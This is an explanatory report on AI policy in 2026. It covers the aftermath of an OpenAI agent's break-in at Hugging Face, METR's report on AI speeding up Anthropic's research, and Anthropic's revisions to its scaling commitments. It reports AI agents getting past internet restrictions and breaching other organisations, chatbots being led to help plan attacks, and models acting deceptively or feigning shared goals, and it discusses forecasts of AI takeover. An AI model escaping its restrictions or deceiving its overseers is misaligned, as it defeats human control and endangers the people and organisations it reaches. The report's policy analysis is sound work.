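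| By 11 September | Senators of both parties demand information from OpenAI | Inquiry |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development | Statement and voluntary promise |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Company decision |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign an accord | Voluntary promise |
| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirms an investigation of AI companies | Inquiry |
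| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election |
| 4 December | Lawmakers still have no agreed bill | None |

The companies acted first. OpenAI locked away the model, delayed its largest training runs, isolated its test systems more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 3 September, six weeks after admitting responsibility for the break-in, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. The reader who replied to Soares was right that laboratories might slow down by themselves, but these first pauses lasted weeks rather than years.

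They also did not solve the problem. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the Press Trust of India reported that another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped most work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

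People inside the industry made several public appeals. Coxon warned as he left Anthropic that AI could kill everyone. The same debate included an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they go, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

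Trump did not want development to slow. According to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026), he dismissed the idea of guardrails within two days of Amodei's essay. The accord he signed two weeks later covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

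### What companies now have to do

By early December the break-in had led to no new federal law on the safety of AI models. The FTC can legally require companies to hand over documents for its investigation, but the investigation doesn't change how anyone trains or tests a model. The senators had only asked for information. Some of the companies' own changes were substantial, but each company can reverse its changes at any time.

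The binding rules that did appear did not stem from the break-in. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027, but Mondaq had described its final form in April 2026, before the break-in, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, but that rule concerns trade and security rather than the control of AI agents.

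Kingdon's theory explains much of this. Congress had a proposal within two days of OpenAI's admission, and Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it followed directly from the incident. Under the bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to be able to shut down their most expensive commercial systems and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. But the bill would probably not have applied to the break-in, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

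A more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, before the break-in. Its sponsors disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill in November to require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The requirement for disclosures and audits concerns how near AGI is as well as how dangerous current systems are. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

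Political support for a bill was missing in July, when Republicans controlled Congress and, as the Associated Press notes, had concentrated on supporting innovation. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump.

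A scandal over export controls is a useful comparison. At the end of October, reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, the Commerce Department had added seven companies to its trade blacklist, and lawmakers of both parties were trying to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The lawmakers could move quickly because several chip bills already existed and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions. This is what Kingdon would predict, and it counts against the idea that Congress cannot respond quickly to anything involving AI. It is a less direct answer to Soares, because suspicion of China already united the two parties.

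### Opinion before and after

Most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast in May and early June, before the break-in, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). The share does not seem to have risen by September, based on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

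| Poll in 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | about three-quarters | about half |

Two pollsters with different methods can easily differ by several points, so this comparison could hide a small rise or fall. The widening gap between the parties is larger, and another comparison supports it. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Much besides the break-in happened in the three years between those polls, so the change may have other causes. If the gap is real, it makes a bipartisan law harder to pass, even though overall concern is high.

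People wanted a fairly moderate response. In CBS News' mid-September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents mostly wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. In a Politico poll from the same week, 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks and 31% opposed one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

The importance people attach to AI may have changed more than their opinion of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey that ended on 3 June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that in a November exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.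 The two figures can't be compared directly, because it is much easier to agree that an issue mattered when a pollster mentions it than to name it ahead of prices or health care in a list of two. Many voters also had data centres in mind, and passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. Electricity bills and water use are a more likely reason for those votes than the Hugging Face break-in.

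### How much of the response the break-in caused

Several important responses had causes of their own:

- Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began work on a bipartisan safety bill. Sources told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason, as LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports.
- Senator Maggie Hassan planned hearings after a government watchdog got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.
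- The FTC had begun its investigation before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, as Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026).
- OpenAI said that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the break-in and, separately, because of what Astra could do. Its safety policy already set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, and Astra was approaching it.

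The AI Kill Switch Act and the first inquiries from senators are the clearest effects of the break-in, followed by OpenAI's delay to its training runs. The other effects were probably indirect, and belong to the gradual build-up of concern that Grace described. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but it did not disclose them until nine days after OpenAI's admission. That admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its records or to speak up. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came within three weeks of the investigators' reports, when the subject was already in the news. The Blaze attributes the essay to warnings from current and former Anthropic employees, and the break-in may have made those warnings easier to give.

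The events also all happened partly because AI agents became much more capable during 2026. Without the break-in, a different incident would probably have drawn attention to the same problem within months, since Anthropic's models had already breached other organisations and OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions again in September. If so, the break-in mainly brought the debate forward by weeks or months.

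Some members of Congress are now preparing for the next incident. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, it plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened and advise Congress on what to do. No such group existed in July, when two lawmakers produced a bill in two days that left out the incident they were responding to.

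## METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic and the revisions it caused

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave evidence about how soon AI systems might do AI research by themselves, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was mainly evidence about whether companies can control them. The report's main findings were that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that its own use of AI was probably the main reason. Newman had called the effect of AI on AI research the most important indicator to watch, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. Anthropic did let a few outsiders see it, but stopped them from publishing most of what they learned.

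### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its account of the work at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team received:

- test scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- records of how much computing power Anthropic used and how efficient its training methods had become
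- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- counts of the code that teams wrote, and figures for what Anthropic spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys about how much AI helped
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out the most sensitive topics

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

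In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on removed information.

### Measuring the pace

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

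Three unreleased models affect this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

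A jump would be much weaker evidence than a faster trend, because it might not happen again. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he estimates a speed-up of only 1.4 after allowing for that gain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay also expected a jump and found that the data fit one well if the trend after it was 1.63 times as steep as before.

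| Way of estimating | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| METR's other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's figure, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump with Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

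The second and third rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that the speed-up looks smaller beside other companies' models because Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Every estimate in the table is above 1, so the claim that Anthropic has sped up is much better supported than the claim that its pace has doubled.

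The confidence interval accounts only for noise in the scores, not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, which is one reason METR's own range is wider. The index relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have sped up less on messier work. Its progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the index can also miss real progress. METR noted that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Members of the team disagreed about how to read the evidence, though most came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

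### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but 80,000 Hours thinks they can't explain why it lasted.

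Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80%. Part of the public evidence is that the faster pace began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In an interview, one researcher also described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely makes important contributions alone, although there were signs that this would soon change.

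Staff also estimated their own gains in informal polls. In February the median answer was that AI made them twice as productive. The average answer was four times as productive with Mythos Preview in the spring, and about 12 times with the best internal model in October. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted the earlier answers because METR had once found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR called the October polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. A company also speeds up less than its employees do if any step in the work remains slow.

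Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version, tried to calculate the gain from the other direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra started from the doubled pace and asked how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Call their contributions to the old pace *m* and *c*. If the total doubles and *c* stays the same, methods must now contribute

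2(m + c) − c = 2m + c

which is 2 + c/m times what they contributed before. If compute had contributed as much as methods, methods must be improving three times as fast, and if it had contributed half as much, two and a half times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. If experimental compute stays on its previous trend, labour must become four to nine times as productive for methods to improve two to three times as fast. She raised the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner. A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving every researcher ten days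 of working time per calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

Cotra's answer is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but it depends heavily on the starting figure, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Starting from Ord's 1.4, the same method requires labour to become only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as productive, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

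### Signs that people had named in advance

Anthropic had named a similar sign in its safety policy. The policy's threshold is met if the company sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

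METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main report, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier version did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a later filing said the company had crossed it.

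Outsiders had already named related signs. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 regarded a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity as a sign of rapid acceleration, and if Cotra is right, that gain has happened. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its author's timelines, but called one very unlikely. Signs named in advance are better than signs people pick out afterwards, though productivity gains are much harder to measure than test scores.

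### Why one doubling does not settle the date

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Suppose that Anthropic needed 12 months for its latest two years' worth of progress, and that each further two years' worth takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time needed for all later steps together is

12 × (r + r² + r³ + …) = 12r / (1 − r) months

If *r* is one half, the steps take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on, for a total of 12 months. This is roughly how people get from a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year. The total is four years if *r* is 0.8 and nine years if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1, Anthropic continues at twice its old pace.

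METR measured only one change of pace, which isn't enough to establish the value of *r*, though it saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. It also looked for anything that would stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better methods, and found nothing significant. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it learned more, so it was not confident about this either.

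### Who changed their forecast

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The next day Cotra ranked the report as the most important news on AI risk in about two years, well ahead of the Hugging Face attack that had surprised her in the summer. In 2022 she had estimated even odds of transformative AI by about 2040. She did not give a new date, but she wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

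Two researchers at Redwood Research also revised their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been seriously wrong, and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, according to 80,000 Hours.

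Later in November, Paul Christiano gave three days of public lectures and then an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel also moved his own forecast earlier. Christiano's view has changed greatly since 2022, when he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, but four years of other evidence came between the two forecasts.

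The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It moved its forecast dates later in December 2025, then earlier in April and August 2026, and earlier again after METR's report, in what it called its Q3.5 update. *AI 2027* placed a doubling of research speed in early 2027, so on this measure events are a few months ahead of the scenario. In late October, Todd had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

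| Forecaster | What the forecast concerns | View after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Greenblatt | Superintelligence | A big update towards one to two years |
| Christiano | AI systems taking over | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can fully automate AI research | At least even odds in 2027, as Mowshowitz's disagreement with it implies |
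| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | A little under even odds in 2027 |

The first two forecasts concern something beyond AGI, while the last two concern something less, because a system that automates AI research might still be poor at many other jobs. Shlegeris' estimate of one in three shows how worried he is, but without his estimate from October we cannot tell how much the report changed his view.

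These revisions also shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence, because all of these people read the same report and many of them discuss each other's work. Cotra, for example, thanked Greenblatt and two members of the AI Futures Project for their comments on her post. A reader who becomes more worried with each revision is partly counting METR's finding more than once.

Larger groups of forecasters gave much later dates, but their newest figures predate the report. In late July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions on AGI showed a median of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, whose median had been 2031 a year earlier. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected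 it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. New forecasts from these groups would show whether METR's evidence persuaded anyone beyond the few people who follow such reports closely.

### From faster research to superintelligence

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but concluded that the speed-up was real. He still thinks people revised their views too quickly. He argues that faster AI research is not evidence that superintelligence will follow, and that extra computing power for experiments may explain part of the speed-up. METR's confident statement covers only training compute. Its 80% estimate implies that experimental compute was not the main cause, but readers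 can't check the reasoning.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two conclusions in the same way. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because it is better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. That would require a loop with three links to stay strong:

- Better models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
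- More research work adds up to more effective research, even without more computing power for experiments. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute stops any large gain, but the shortage could still appear later, so he updated only slightly.
- More effective research produces better models. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress having become easier, which is some evidence for this link.

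He adds that a sceptic who doubts that AI caused the speed-up can't dismiss all three, because something must explain why progress got faster.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research within two years, and a 40% chance that superintelligence will quickly follow if it does. Her probability of both is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. She thinks METR's finding is four times as likely if automation is near as if it isn't, so she raises her probability of automation from 30% to about 63%.

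| Likelihood ratio for automation | Likelihood ratio for superintelligence following | New probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 18% |

If she treats the report as equally strong evidence for both claims, her estimate rises to 46%. Davidson's moderate update on the second claim corresponds roughly to the next row. If Tadepalli is right that the finding has no bearing on what follows automation, she should stop at 25%. If experimental compute also explains enough of the speed-up to halve the first ratio, she should stop at 18%. That is still one and a half times her original 12%, so his objection is a reason to raise her estimate by less, but not to leave it unchanged.

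Davidson's middle position seems the most reasonable. An increase in speed without a compute shortage is some evidence that a later increase will not run into one. But the forecasts of superintelligence within a year depend on the loop continuing through several more doublings, and METR observed only the first.

### Whether the news was new

Mowshowitz objects that people should have become this worried months earlier. Before METR published, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. Its leaders had repeatedly said that AI was accelerating their work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, although it attributed this to reasoning models rather than to AI doing research. Mowshowitz made only minor updates to his views in November. He thought large updates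 were probably wise, but a sign of earlier mistakes.

His objection is compatible with both large and small updates in November. Suppose a forecaster had ignored Anthropic's claims and gave AGI within three years a 20% chance. With a likelihood ratio of 4, METR's finding raises that estimate to 50%. A colleague who had believed the company was already at 45%. She thought METR had a 90% chance of confirming a large speed-up if AGI is near and a 65% chance if it is not, so the confirmation raises her estimate only to 53%. Both updated correctly in November, and her update was smaller because she had already taken the company's claims into account.

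The colleague also took a risk by revising her estimate early, because it should have fallen to about 19% if METR had found no large speed-up. Anyone who would have explained away that result had no good reason to treat a finding of a large speed-up as evidence.

Readers had good reasons to wait for outside confirmation before accepting Anthropic's claims of faster progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from seeming to improve quickly, and its staff polls were unreliable. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, since progress depends on computing power and returns diminish. Because the team had been doubtful before it saw the internal data, its change of mind gave readers evidence that the company's claims could not.

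Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now gone too far by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than a possibility. He advises against plans that assume more time than that, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

A third objection came from dprkay, who worried that METR's graph, with its trend lines, presented the result too strongly when so little data was public. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

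McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speed-up could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the danger worse. Shlegeris replied to Ord's reading of the test scores that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

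A forecaster can allow for this as she would for an unchecked proof, by asking how often METR would reach the same conclusion in error. Suppose she thinks a real doubling has a 60% chance if AGI is near and a 15% chance if it is not. METR would report a real doubling 85% of the time, but would also report one 20% of the time when there was none. The probability of such a report is then

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 59%

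if AGI is near, and

0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.20 = about 30%

if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2, and her 20% rises to 33% instead of 50%.

How much to discount METR's finding depends on whether Anthropic's cuts could have created a false impression. The cuts probably did not produce the finding, because METR was free to state its conclusion and to reveal that evidence was missing. Evidence about what drives a speed-up is also more likely to support the finding than to undermine it. The possibility that METR misread ambiguous data is therefore more worrying than Anthropic's choice of what to show, and no outsider can now check METR's reading. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, but a second account from the same company would not solve that problem.

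### What officials did by early December

Most of what officials knew about AI's risks came from companies describing themselves, but METR had given governments an outside account of AI progress.

Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that senators called for action on AI in late November. Geoffrey Hinton, who after GPT-4 had shortened his own estimate to 5 to 20 years, briefed EU leaders in Dublin. As of 4 December, Congress had still not agreed on an AI safety bill. Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is the proposal that best fits METR's findings, but it predates the report. It includes audits for models that AI helps to build with little human involvement. METR also found that people still direct most of the work at Anthropic, so such an audit rule might not yet apply to the speed-up METR measured.

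Officials also lacked a comparable account of any other leading company. OpenAI published figures on how its initial training had improved over time, urged other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to monitor the pace of development. If they did, companies would be easier to compare, but OpenAI's figures would still be self-reported.

The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full version of METR's report. Legislators could then read the evidence behind the 80% estimate without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

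## Promises to act when a threshold is crossed

Officials who obtained METR's full report would still have to agree on how to respond. An if-then commitment settles the response in advance. The developer promises to have specified protections in place if an AI model reaches a specified capability, and to delay training or release until those protections are in place. Several companies have adopted if-then commitments, although some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distrusted such thresholds, and RAND advised against automatic responses.

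*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that promises to act when a threshold is crossed can appeal to people who disagree about timelines. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year can expect the protections then too, and a person who thinks it will never arrive expects to do little more than run tests. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He has a personal interest in it, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

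His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has four parts:

- The threshold is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
- A test shows whether a model is near that threshold.
- The required action is to release the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such help, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model.
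- Someone enforces the promise. Karnofsky expected company boards and outside auditors to do this at first, and thought regulators might be ready after about two years.

### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

To test whether a model helps novices make a weapon, researchers would ideally give one group a laboratory and the model, and another group only the laboratory. Nobody can run this test, because participants who succeeded would have made a weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, but such trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. Answering questions is easier for a model than coaching a novice through laboratory work. A model that fails is therefore probably safe, but a model could pass and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

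Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and that a model over the threshold would pass the quick test 99% of the time. If only 10% of models below the threshold would pass, a pass raises her estimate to 52%. Once models know enough biology that 90% of those below the threshold would pass, a pass raises it only to 11%.

In its announcement of a revised policy, Anthropic (2026) says it reached this point, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

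Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer and acting when tests suggest the threshold is near. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards against weapons misuse without being sure they were needed. But because it was unsure, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

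Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones. The new promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
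| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | Nothing about delay, though Anthropic added in April that it might still pause |

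The situation in the last row, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, is probably the most likely. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. The company needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, only if its case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies already impose.

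Anthropic said it made the change because its tests were ambiguous, governments had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher-level requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would be unable to do safety research on leading models.

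Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that one of his original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. The old policy had some success at this. Anthropic built better filters for dangerous requests so that it could comply, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

Critics objected that a promise is more than a management tool. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Showing that the new policy is more realistic doesn't answer this objection. Someone may, for example, have taken a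 job at Anthropic because of a promise the company later withdrew.

Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. The company would still pause unless it could point to such a rival. Version 3.0 goes further by having Anthropic continue unless it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

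### Whether a revision reflects learning

Companies have good reason to revise these policies. Karnofsky called early work on them "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards could look badly conceived after another year or two. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need them, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Keeping the original rule would have meant spending effort on what Anthropic by then thought was the wrong danger.

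*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that companies act on the triggers they might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals. Models have now done such things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. This would prevent people from changing the threshold after models reach it, but nobody made those promises in 2020, and it is easy to write a list in hindsight that recent models satisfy.

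A better check is what evidence led to the revision. Anthropic made its 2024 change because it had reassessed a danger. Its main reasons in 2026 were competition, politics, and the difficulty of testing and protecting models, and it did not argue that the dangers had turned out to be smaller. It had learned that its promise to pause was hard to keep, but such a promise is only useful in those circumstances.

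Some revisions are harder to classify. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It justified the change by the danger itself, saying that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users and that few employees could steal a model. Even so, a company that narrows a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

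### A threshold Anthropic met by forecast

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research as its models approached that threshold.

| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level research, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
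| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research |

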